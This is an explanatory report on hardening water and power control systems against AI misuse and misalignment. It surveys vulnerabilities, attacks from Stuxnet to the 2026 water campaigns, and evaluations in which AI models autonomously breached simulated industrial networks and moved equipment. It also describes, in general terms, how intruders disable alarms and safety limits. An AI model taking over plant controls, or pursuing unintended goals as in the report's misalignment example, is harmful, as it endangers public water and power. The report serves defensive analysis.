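# Hardening industrial control systems as a hedge against misaligned or misused AI

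## Industrial control systems and what hardening them means

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers and networks that runs a physical process such as pumping water or switching electric power. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), which is any hardware or software that monitors or controls physical equipment, including the ventilation and door locks of an office building. Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles data such as email, accounts and customer records. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US standards agency NIST, OT is found in all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure, including energy, water, chemicals and transport. NIST began revising the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), but the 2023 edition is still the latest final version.

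Industrial control systems once ran on specialised hardware, used proprietary communication protocols and had no link to outside networks. Owners have since connected them to corporate networks and rebuilt them with ordinary computers and operating systems. These changes cut costs and allow remote operation, but they also removed much of the systems' isolation. Plants also depend on one another. NIST describes how losing a radio network that carries a grid operator's control signals could take a large generating unit offline, unbalance the grid and cause a blackout that also stops oil pipelines and water treatment.

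The security of this equipment matters for AI risk because the equipment lets software act on the physical world. An AI system, or a person using one, could cause harm well beyond lost or stolen data by taking control of a plant's computers.

### A control loop in a water plant

Drinking-water plants add chlorine to kill bacteria and viruses. Some of the chlorine reacts with organic matter, and only the remainder, called the residual, keeps disinfecting. NHMRC's *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, part of Australia's drinking water guidelines, measures the treatment by multiplying the residual, in milligrams per litre, by the contact time in minutes. A residual of 0.5 mg/L held for 30 minutes gives 15. If the figure falls too low, pathogens survive, and even a short lapse can put public health at serious risk. Too much chlorine forms byproducts that may also be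 harmful.

Suppose a plant must keep the chlorine residual at 0.5 milligrams per litre. If water flows through at 100 litres a second and impurities use up 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre, the dosing pump must add 1.5 milligrams to each litre, or 150 milligrams a second. A flow meter and a chlorine analyser send their readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors. The PLC sets the pump in proportion to the flow, so if the flow doubles to 200 litres a second, the pump adds 300 milligrams a second. The PLC also compares the measured residual with the target, called the set point. If a storm washes leaves into the river and impurities now use up 1.2 milligrams per litre, the residual drops to 0.3, and the PLC raises the dose until the analyser reads 0.5 again.

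Real plants repeat this arrangement at every stage. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes a research plant in Singapore with six treatment stages, each with its own PLC. Each PLC runs its program in a loop, reading the latest sensor values and computing the next signals for the valves and pumps.

The operator follows all this on a screen, the human-machine interface, which shows the flow, the residual and the state of the pump. The operator can also change the set point from this screen, and normally nobody touches the pump itself.

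SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software layer above the individual loops, which operators use to monitor and control equipment at many sites. A water utility may have a treatment plant, several wells and several pumping stations, all connected to one control centre. In NIST's example, the central server collects readings from each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or every 60 seconds, and sends new set points as needed. It also raises alarms and stores past readings. The PLC makes fast adjustments locally, without waiting for a message from the centre each time.

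An intruder could interfere at any of these levels, with different results. NIST's list of possible incidents includes changed commands or alarm thresholds, altered controller software, and false readings on the operator's screen. False readings can hide a change or mislead the operator into taking a harmful action.

### How OT differs from office IT

In a plant, human safety comes first and continuous operation close behind, with secrecy well down the list. Office security staff worry first about the secrecy and accuracy of data, and a restart takes only a few minutes. NIST's rule that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable" excludes some measures that are routine in offices. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible for email, but in a control room it could keep an operator from closing a valve during an emergency.

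Operators also can't switch the equipment off whenever it needs repair. Many processes run around the clock, so engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead and test each software update before installing it. They also keep equipment much longer than offices do. NIST puts the life of office components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15, sometimes more. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies, puts the life cycle of OT equipment at decades. Some of these old devices have too little memory or computing power for encryption. Even a routine network scan, which IT departments use to list their machines, may knock one offline.

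The most important difference for an attacker is in the protocols, the formats in which devices exchange messages. Engineers designed many of them for reliability, at a time when only the plant's own staff and machines could reach the network. A PLC that uses such a protocol carries out any correctly formed command, no matter who sent it. According to CISA, most OT networks still operate without authentication (a check on who sent a message) or encryption (which hides its contents).

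Secure versions of the common protocols have existed for more than two decades. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CISA published guidance on February 10, 2026 about why so few operators use them. The agency had interviewed operators in five sectors, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises their reasons as cost, complexity and fear of disrupting a working plant. For instance, certain messages that protect electrical equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older devices could check a digital signature in that time. Tests might not bear out these fears, but the fears are enough to delay a purchase. They come partly from a misunderstanding, because many of those interviewed thought secure communication meant encrypting everything. A signature alone proves who sent a command and that nobody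 altered it on the way, which matters far more for a chlorine pump than keeping the command secret.

### Safety systems and the physical outcome

An intruder who controls a plant's computers does not necessarily control what happens in its pipes and tanks. Engineers have always had to plan for failed sensors, stuck valves and tired operators, and the protections they built against accidents also hinder intruders.

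The most formal of these is the safety instrumented system, which is common in refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Traditionally it had no connection to the ordinary control system, so a failure in one left the other working. Some newer products link the two or combine them in a single device. This gives engineers better information, but the shared device or connection may also let an intruder reach the safety system from the control system. CISA advises owners to keep control and safety systems in separate parts of the network.

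Water plants have simpler counterparts. Nasby (2020) describes a municipal well whose outlet has a chlorine analyser that triggers a shutdown when the residual is too high or low. Larger plants may measure an important quantity with two identical instruments and raise an alarm when the readings disagree, according to Taumata Arowai's *Monitoring, water treatment and drinking-water*, guidance from New Zealand's water regulator. With three instruments, the plant can discard the odd reading and keep running on the two that agree. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Feed Equipment* requires that staff be able to override automatic chemical feeders by hand.

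Some protections contain no computer. A mechanical relief valve opens at its rated pressure whatever command the PLC sends, and a dial gauge on the pipe shows the true pressure even when the control room screen is wrong.

How well these protections work depends largely on how independent they are. If an intruder raises the set point in the chlorine loop, the pump adds more chlorine. A separate analyser with its own shutdown circuit would then stop the flow, and the town's supply would be interrupted, but it would avoid an overdose. If the shutdown logic runs on the PLC that the intruder already controls, the intruder may be able to disable it. Duplicate equipment guards well against random breakdown, but two identical devices share the same flaws, and NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a deliberate attack.

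A safe shutdown also causes some harm, since people and industries depend on the water or power that has stopped. Manual controls require staff who know how to use them and who may have to drive to a remote site first. Manual controls suit a dosing pump better than a power grid, where some actions must happen faster than a person can react.

An attacker who wants a particular physical result therefore has to understand the process as well as the computers. Defenders face the same difficulty, and NIST notes that working out the physical effects of an incident often takes both process specialists and control system specialists.

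### The aims of hardening

Hardening means changes that make a system harder to attack, limit the damage of an attack, or speed up recovery.

Keeping attackers out is the most familiar of these aims. It includes taking control devices off the public internet, separating the plant's network from the office network, and checking the identity of anyone who logs in from outside.

Limiting damage starts from the assumption that somebody has got in anyway. CISA's guidance rests on this assumption, which is part of zero trust, the principle that no user or device should be trusted merely for being inside the network. Independent safety systems and relief valves help limit the damage, as do internal barriers that keep the loss of one treatment stage from becoming the loss of all six. NIST also asks for graceful degradation, which means a plant should be able to step down from full automation to a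 mode in which operators do more of the work, and from there to manual operation, in which staff run it by hand because the control system is unavailable or untrusted. Attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026, and some had to switch to manual operation, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026).

To recover quickly, staff need clean copies of each PLC's program, the licensed software to reload it, spare parts and some practice. Offices routinely make backups, but CISA warns that some OT devices allow only manual or partial backups and that others allow none. For those devices, staff may be able to restore the plant only from engineering drawings and printouts of the control logic.

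The balance between preventing break-ins and limiting their damage matters particularly for AI risk. If AI makes break-ins easier and more frequent, spending on barriers could lose value while a relief valve or a practised crew keeps most of its value. How far this holds depends partly on what AI systems can do against industrial equipment.

### Misuse, misalignment and what makes a measure a hedge

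*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) divides the risk from AI to infrastructure into malicious use by outsiders and failures or vulnerabilities in the AI systems that operators install. This division is workable for a plant owner, but for AI risk more broadly it helps to separate harms by the aim behind them.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. A criminal group that breaks into a water utility with a model's help is misusing the model, which is doing what its user wants. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. An AI agent that entered the same utility to pursue a goal nobody had given it would be misaligned. If a dosing program adds too much chlorine because a sensor has drifted, that is an ordinary malfunction rather than misuse or misalignment, though all three could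 have the same effect on the water.

The physical protections work the same way in all these cases, because a relief valve responds to pressure whatever the intent behind it. But barriers at the edge of the network do little about an AI system that the operator has deliberately let in, which is becoming a practical concern. Crichton and colleagues found no explicit examples of generative AI in OT in 2024. By early 2026 Robert M. Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, was reporting early deployments of AI that makes operating decisions, with owners considering or trying it at sites including battery, solar and wind farms. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) gives no count of such deployments, and the company sells monitoring for these networks. Its advice to keep the ability to run a plant without AI is sound even if adoption is slower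 than Lee expects.

A hedge is a measure that limits harm when the main defence fails. The main defence here is AI that behaves as its developers intend and that they guard well against misuse. Hardening is a hedge only to the extent that it keeps working after that defence has failed. A mechanical valve easily meets this condition, but an AI monitor on the plant's network may not if it runs on the same model as the attacker and has the same faults. Hardening also protects only the systems it is applied to, so securing a water plant does not reduce the risk from a pathogen designed with AI.

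The value of such a hedge has a simple form. Let *p* be the yearly probability that a misused or misaligned AI system gains control of a plant's computers, and *h* the expected harm if it does. If hardening lowers these to *p′* and *h′* at a yearly cost *c*, the harm it averts per unit of spending is

(*p* × *h* − *p′* × *h′*) / *c*

Keeping attackers out lowers *p*, while limiting damage and recovering quickly lower *h*. In an invented example, cutting the probability from 1% to 0.5% and the harm from $50 million to $20 million reduces the expected loss from $500,000 to $100,000 a year. If the work costs $200,000 a year, each dollar spent averts two dollars of expected harm. The same work also protects against ordinary criminals and equipment faults, and a fair comparison has to state whether it counts that benefit.

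Nobody knows *p* precisely, and the same money could be spent on other things. One is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and operators intend. It could lower the risk at every plant at once, and in many other places. The question is therefore how much AI risk each dollar spent on industrial control systems removes, compared with a dollar spent elsewhere.

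## Known weaknesses and recorded attacks

Nobody can directly measure how likely an AI-driven attack on a plant is or how much harm it would do. The closest evidence is the record of past attacks by people and counts of the weaknesses they could exploit.

### Published vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use a device in a way its owner did not authorise. When researchers or manufacturers report one in industrial equipment, CISA usually publishes an advisory. The security company Forescout counted just over 500 advisories in 2025, more than in any earlier year, covering over 2,000 vulnerabilities.

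SynSaber, another security company, examined the 670 vulnerabilities that CISA published in the first half of 2023 and found that about a third had no fix from the manufacturer, up from 13% in the same months of 2022. The increase more likely reflects which products researchers examined than a decline in the equipment, since manufacturers rarely fix products they no longer support. Even where a fix exists, a plant may run for years without it, because installing it can mean stopping the process.

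The totals are a weak guide to danger. They go up when more people search for flaws, and a manufacturer that never examines its own products adds nothing to them. A flaw in a controller that runs thousands of plants counts the same as one in a product with ten buyers. The totals also mostly leave out weaknesses that are part of the design, such as control protocols without authentication, which are often all an attacker needs. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, the Iran-linked hackers tampered with US water controllers that were reachable from the internet, and used no previously unknown flaw.

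### Devices reachable from the internet

Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, estimated that the number of industrial control devices reachable from the public internet rose from about 160,000 to 180,000 worldwide during 2024. Censys, another security company, counted more than 145,000 exposed control services in 175 countries that year, about a third of them in the US. Their figures differ because the companies define industrial equipment differently.

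Both figures can overstate the number of plants in danger. In a separate US count, Censys judged that more than half of the exposed systems probably ran building functions such as heating and ventilation. Some apparent controllers are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. The estimates can also be too low. In a bulletin of July 30, 2026, CISA warned that attackers were getting in through undocumented cellular modems that operators, suppliers or contractors had installed and that routine scans may miss. It addressed the warning even to utilities with mature security programmes, whose staff may believe that none of their systems are online.

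What an exposed device can do matters as much as the number of exposed devices. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the harm at each utility depended on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. No external scan can determine either of these factors.

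### Inspections of US water systems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water safety, announced in May 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had broken legal requirements meant to reduce the risk of physical attacks and cyberattacks. According to a news report on the announcement, the failures included leaving default passwords in place and not cutting off former employees' access. The EPA had taken more than 100 enforcement actions under this part of the law since 2020.

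The law requires all but the smallest water systems to assess their risks and write an emergency plan, so a utility could fail the inspection over an incomplete document. The 70% figure therefore does not mean that an intruder could have taken over that share of the plants. The EPA also chose which systems to inspect, and these may be better or worse than the rest. It had no broader cybersecurity rule to inspect against because it had withdrawn one after legal challenges (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*).

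In November 2024 the EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a review of 1,062 drinking water systems serving more than 193 million people. The review covered only what an outsider could see from the internet. It found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems, about 9% of those reviewed, which serve some 27 million people. Another 211 had less serious weaknesses. The 9% figure is lower than the inspectors' 70% because the reviewers and the inspectors were looking for different things. The review would not have detected a weakness inside a network, such as a password shared by the whole staff.

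Newer figures are sparse. The EPA reports that it directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities at water systems in 2025 but does not state how many remained. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the US has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so the agency's own repairs can have reached only a small fraction of them. Many of the others may have little to repair. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote-access technology out of his system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

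### Attacks before 2026

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Stuxnet reached the centrifuges even though the plant's control network had no internet connection. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium throughout. Journalists have traced the operation to the US and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

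The first blackout caused by a cyberattack happened on December 23, 2015, when intruders took over operators' workstations at three Ukrainian power distribution companies and switched off substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. Crews restored it by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which they could do because the equipment still had manual controls. The intruders had also disabled some of the control computers, and the companies ran parts of their networks without normal automation for months.

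In December 2016 attackers struck Ukraine again, this time with software that switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its power for a little over an hour. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable devices that protect power lines from overload, so that crews restoring power by hand might damage the equipment.

The 2017 Triton attack targeted the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The intruders' software caused a fault that made the safety controllers shut the plant down, and this happened twice before investigators understood why. No explosion or toxic release followed, and public accounts are vague about how long the restarts took. The attack is worrying mainly because the intruders were exposed by their own mistake. Had their software worked, the plant might have kept running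 without its last automatic protection. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

In November 2023, hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers took over a controller at a water utility's pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Part of the equipment came from an Israeli manufacturer. The US government ties the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Staff switched to manual operation, and residents kept their water. The campaign compromised at least 75 devices in the US, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, CISA and partners. In western Ireland, hackers who attacked the same make of equipment left about 180 homes without water for two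 days.

Attacks on heat and power continued in Europe. In January 2024 an attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for nearly two days in freezing weather, Dragos reported. In December 2025 attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy system through distributed energy resources (small generators spread over many sites), according to NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system. Poland's national cyber response team found that the attackers cut communication with more than 30 wind and solar farms, though the farms kept producing electricity.

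### The warnings of spring and summer 2026

The US began airstrikes against Iran in February 2026, and federal agencies soon expected retaliation against utilities. The EPA reminded water systems in an alert that Iranian-affiliated hackers had already forced some of them to operate manually for a time. On April 7, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies warned in a joint advisory that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at local governments, water systems and energy companies. In some cases the hackers had changed the data on operators' screens. The agencies said a few victims had suffered operational disruption and financial loss, but did not name them or give amounts.

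In a July 22 update, CISA announced that the hackers were targeting equipment from more manufacturers than the agencies had first reported, so owners of other brands could not assume they were safe. According to the FBI, CISA and partners, the intruders at one victim left the controller's ordinary program working but added instructions that overrode the limits meant to keep the process safe. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, which let equipment enter unsafe conditions without warning to operators.

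Disabling a plant's alarms goes well beyond the slogans attackers displayed in 2023. Operators notice a slogan at once, but a plant that runs normally with its alarms disabled may give no sign of trouble until something else goes wrong. Rewriting a PLC defeats only the protections that run on it, so these cases add to the argument for protections that run independently of the PLC.

### The July campaign against water systems

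The attacks became public days after the update. One Monday morning, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Crews took the plant offline, the city asked residents to save water, and a local storage tank supplied the town in the meantime. McLaughlin reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. State officials then told Braham that other towns had the same problem. Several Minnesota communities reported problems between July 26 and 28, and Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. State officials eventually put the number of affected systems in Minnesota at more than 30.

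Other states were also affected. A pumping station failed at night in Clayton County, near Atlanta, and officials told residents to boil their water. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. On August 6, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* put the number at 12 or more. Robert M. Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin that he could not recall another attack that had affected operations at so many targets at once, and that he knew of victims outside the water sector.

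The intruders mostly locked operators out by changing the passwords on controllers and cutting them off from the control room, so staff could no longer see or adjust what the equipment was doing. At least one organisation also found that somebody had altered its controllers' programs at several sites. The FBI and EPA suspected that outside contractors had made the campaign easier to repeat, since a contractor who installs similar networks for many towns may give them all the same weakness. This may help explain how so many small utilities failed in the same few days.

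Losing control of a pump can affect water quality even if nobody touches the chemicals. Pipes leak, and the pressure inside normally pushes water out through the cracks. When the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. Officials therefore issue boil-water notices, often before any test has found contamination. CISA reported both boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", meaning that some plants kept running by hand, whereas Braham returned to normal within hours. The available accounts do not give the longest recovery time.

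In late August CISA published its first national count. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the agency as observing activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July. "Targeting" includes failed attempts, and an exposed system may be only part of a utility. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), the agency also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

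Accounts of the damage differ somewhat. SecureWorld describes the incidents as largely attempts to explore systems and gain access, which does not fit well with stopped pumps and boil-water notices. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a think-tank commentary, credits manual controls and backup supplies with preventing severe effects such as flooding or contamination, but the FBI and EPA had already listed flooding among the effects victims reported. The most defensible summary is that a minority of the targets suffered real but local disruption. The accounts conflict less on contamination. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, summarising an NBC News report of July 31, notes that officials had found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

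### Who attacked the water systems

The US government has formally blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for the activity described in the April advisory and its July update. As of August 12, it had not formally attributed the wave that began in late July, and McLaughlin found that no known Iranian group had taken credit. The public case against Iran is still strong. US intelligence agencies assessed within days that Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, according to officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS News that she would be shocked if Iran were not behind them.

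CSIS later reported that CyberAv3ngers had claimed the attacks as a warning to the US. That claim is weak evidence, since Iranian groups often exaggerate what they have done. The group's repeated targeting of the same kind of equipment in the same sector is stronger evidence. On November 30, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published the most detailed case so far. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the team linked CyberAv3ngers to attacks on US water utilities and the UK energy sector, and concluded that the group had spent 18 months preparing.

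Even if the group is responsible, Iran's leaders may not have ordered the attacks. CSIS argues that the war had damaged the government's communications and spread authority among lower-ranking officers, so someone in the middle of the hierarchy could have made the decision. Formal attribution is also a political act, and CSIS suggests that Washington may have held back to protect its negotiations with Iran. US sanctions on Iranian hackers on August 24 do not settle who was responsible. They targeted a team at Iran's intelligence ministry that the Treasury accused of other break-ins (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*), while CyberAv3ngers belongs to the Revolutionary Guard.

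### The UK power plant

In late August the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July, and other journalists followed up the story (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* (Woollacott, 2026) called it apparently the first attack of its kind in the country.

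The government confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that an incident had affected "a small-scale energy generator" but posed no risk to the wider energy system. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, said the generator was tiny and nobody had lost power, but The Jerusalem Post reported that he would not say who was responsible or when and where the incident happened. A grid normally keeps enough spare capacity to cover the failure of a much larger station, so losing one tiny generator would be unlikely to cause a blackout.

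The National (2026) reported that CyberAv3ngers was the suspected culprit. A group called APT Iran denied on Telegram that Iran had targeted the UK, but the denial carries less weight because the US joint advisory lists "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. He added that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown.

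The four days are also hard to interpret, because the intruders may have done serious damage, or a careful owner may have kept the plant off while engineers checked every controller. Mueller told Greig that the attack was a major escalation because someone who understood such a plant could cause real damage, and that the safety risk would be greater if they reached the controls of a turbine or boiler. No public account shows that these intruders reached those controls.

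### Access kept for later use

A state may break into a network in peacetime and do nothing visible, keeping its access so that it can disrupt the network in a crisis. Security officials call this pre-positioning. The best-known case involves a group that the US government calls Volt Typhoon and links to China. US officials believe the group wants to be able to disrupt American infrastructure during a conflict, for example over Taiwan. China denies involvement.

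In February 2024 CISA and partner agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Dragos later reported that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The Washington Post's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) recounts an earlier intrusion into a water system in Guam, which hosts major US military bases. Microsoft detected the intrusion in late 2022, and US intelligence agencies attributed it to China in the following months.

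Most of the published evidence on Volt Typhoon concerns office networks from which the group could have moved towards control systems. Access to those networks does not prove that the group could operate the plant, let alone produce a chosen physical effect. But long access gives intruders time to collect drawings, passwords and operating procedures, and to learn how the plant's processes work, knowledge that an attacker with only a few hours would lack.

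The Iranian campaign began in a similar way. CSIS traces the hackers' access to January 2025, well before the war, and regards the July attacks as opportunistic use of that access. The joint advisory also reports that the intruders copied programs from some controllers, and they would still have those copies even if the owners later changed every password.

The record of attacks is an incomplete guide to risk because intruders can keep a foothold in a network without causing an outage. The public learns of a foothold only when a defender finds it and an agency or company decides to publish the finding. A long period without reported attacks could mean that a network is secure or that intruders have access and are waiting to use it.

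### Weak defences and limited harm

The July intrusions are evidence that defences are poor. CSIS describes them as basic, relying on default passwords and on equipment that anyone could reach from the internet. Hackers had exploited the same weaknesses in 2023, when federal agencies told owners to fix them. More than two and a half years later, enough utilities still had them for attackers to hit dozens in a few days. US officials have since warned that hackers are also using an AI-written script against common controllers, but the July campaign would have needed little sophistication even without one.

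Yet the damage has stayed small. The blackouts in Ukraine lasted hours, and the longest loss of heat or water in the cases above lasted about two days. No publicly recorded attack on a control system has caused mass casualties or a long regional blackout. The nearest thing to a long regional outage came in May 2021, when criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They did not need to touch the pipeline's controllers, because the company shut it down as a precaution. It stayed shut for about five days while filling stations ran dry.

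Several things have limited the harm. Manual controls and stored water helped in Minnesota, as hand-operated breakers had in Ukraine. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SecureWorld that water systems differ widely and most are small, so a successful attack on one does not threaten the rest of the country. Operators doubt that a remote intruder could easily poison a supply. According to CSIS, Iranian hackers tried to do this in Israel in April 2020 by raising chlorine levels, but no poisoning resulted.

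Attackers may also have held back. CSIS argues that the 2026 campaign was mainly psychological, and a stopped pump in a small town can frighten people across the country without provoking the response that mass deaths would. China has reason to save its access for a war. This restraint protects the public only as long as the attackers' aims don't change.

Luck has also helped limit the damage. In Kyiv in 2016, in Saudi Arabia in 2017 and at the American victim in the July 2026 advisory, intruders targeted functions that keep equipment safe. The first two attempts failed at least partly because of the attackers' own errors. In the American case the intruders did override safety limits, though the agencies reported no physical disaster. These near misses suggest that the worst plausible attack would do far more harm than the average recorded one.

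The record is also short. In the 16 years from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010 to 2026, no attack on control systems caused a long regional outage. If the chance of such an outage were 17% every year, independent of other years, the probability of seeing none in that period would be 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%. The absence of one is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of one in three, but only weak evidence against one in ten. The calculation also assumes that attackers' skills and aims stay constant, and the change from slogans in 2023 to disabled alarms in 2026 is a reason to doubt that.

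## What AI has been shown to do against industrial systems

The attackers in that record were people, and they needed either specialist skill or a badly protected target to cause physical effects. If AI can supply the skill, past attacks understate the risk. Researchers have tested this possibility since 2025, and investigators have found AI-written code in real intrusions.

The results are easy to misread because a headline about AI hacking a water plant can describe very different events. The model may have only written a plan or may have carried one out. The testers may have given it access to the network or left it to break in. The target may have been a simulation, laboratory equipment or a plant serving customers. Many of the results also come from companies that sell industrial security and benefit when customers are worried.

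### From the office network to the control network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are isolated imitations of real networks. One range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology. Another, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network, because intruders can reach a plant through its office network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete.

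In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it never finished Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions against reading much into the failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. It may never have had a proper chance to attack the industrial part.

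By May a later version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic had not launched a new product in between, so a plant owner who follows only model launches could miss a change like this one.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate. At 30% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

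That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures, which was true in AISI's ranges. They had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers also gave it network access at the start. Cooling Tower is therefore evidence that a model can carry out an attack on a simulated industrial network when it already has access and nobody is monitoring the network.

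AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately build in an attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's news article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

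This answers one objection to the spring results, that the models had only followed paths the testers laid for them. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates a company's network, not a power station. Results from it are evidence of how an intruder might get near a control system, but not of what a model could do once it had access to one.

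In October 2026, Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, reported that AI models had met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models worked on unfamiliar systems and changed their approach when something blocked them. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment, as Daws (2026) also reports in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*.

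Many small utilities would need more than sixteen minutes to get a technician on the phone. But the timing started after somebody had breached the perimeter, and meeting every objective doesn't mean succeeding on every attempt. Moving equipment also may not cause a particular harm, because an independent safety system may still prevent it.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in such findings, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed assessments of industrial sites. The firm also tested 18 American and Chinese models on general intrusion and concluded that a leading one could go from initial access to full control of a network without human direction. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, the firm says its own countermeasures cut the attackers' success by more than 95%. An independent tester should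 check that figure before anyone relies on it. The finding about attack is easier to accept because AISI reached a similar one.

### How quickly the capability is growing

AISI tracks progress by measuring a model's "time horizon" on many separate hacking tasks. This is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

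In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months, or grew about 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is about 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

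Other measurements show similar progress. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of software tasks that models can complete, using data published by the non-profit METR. The research group Epoch AI combined several cyber tests into one index. On that index, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

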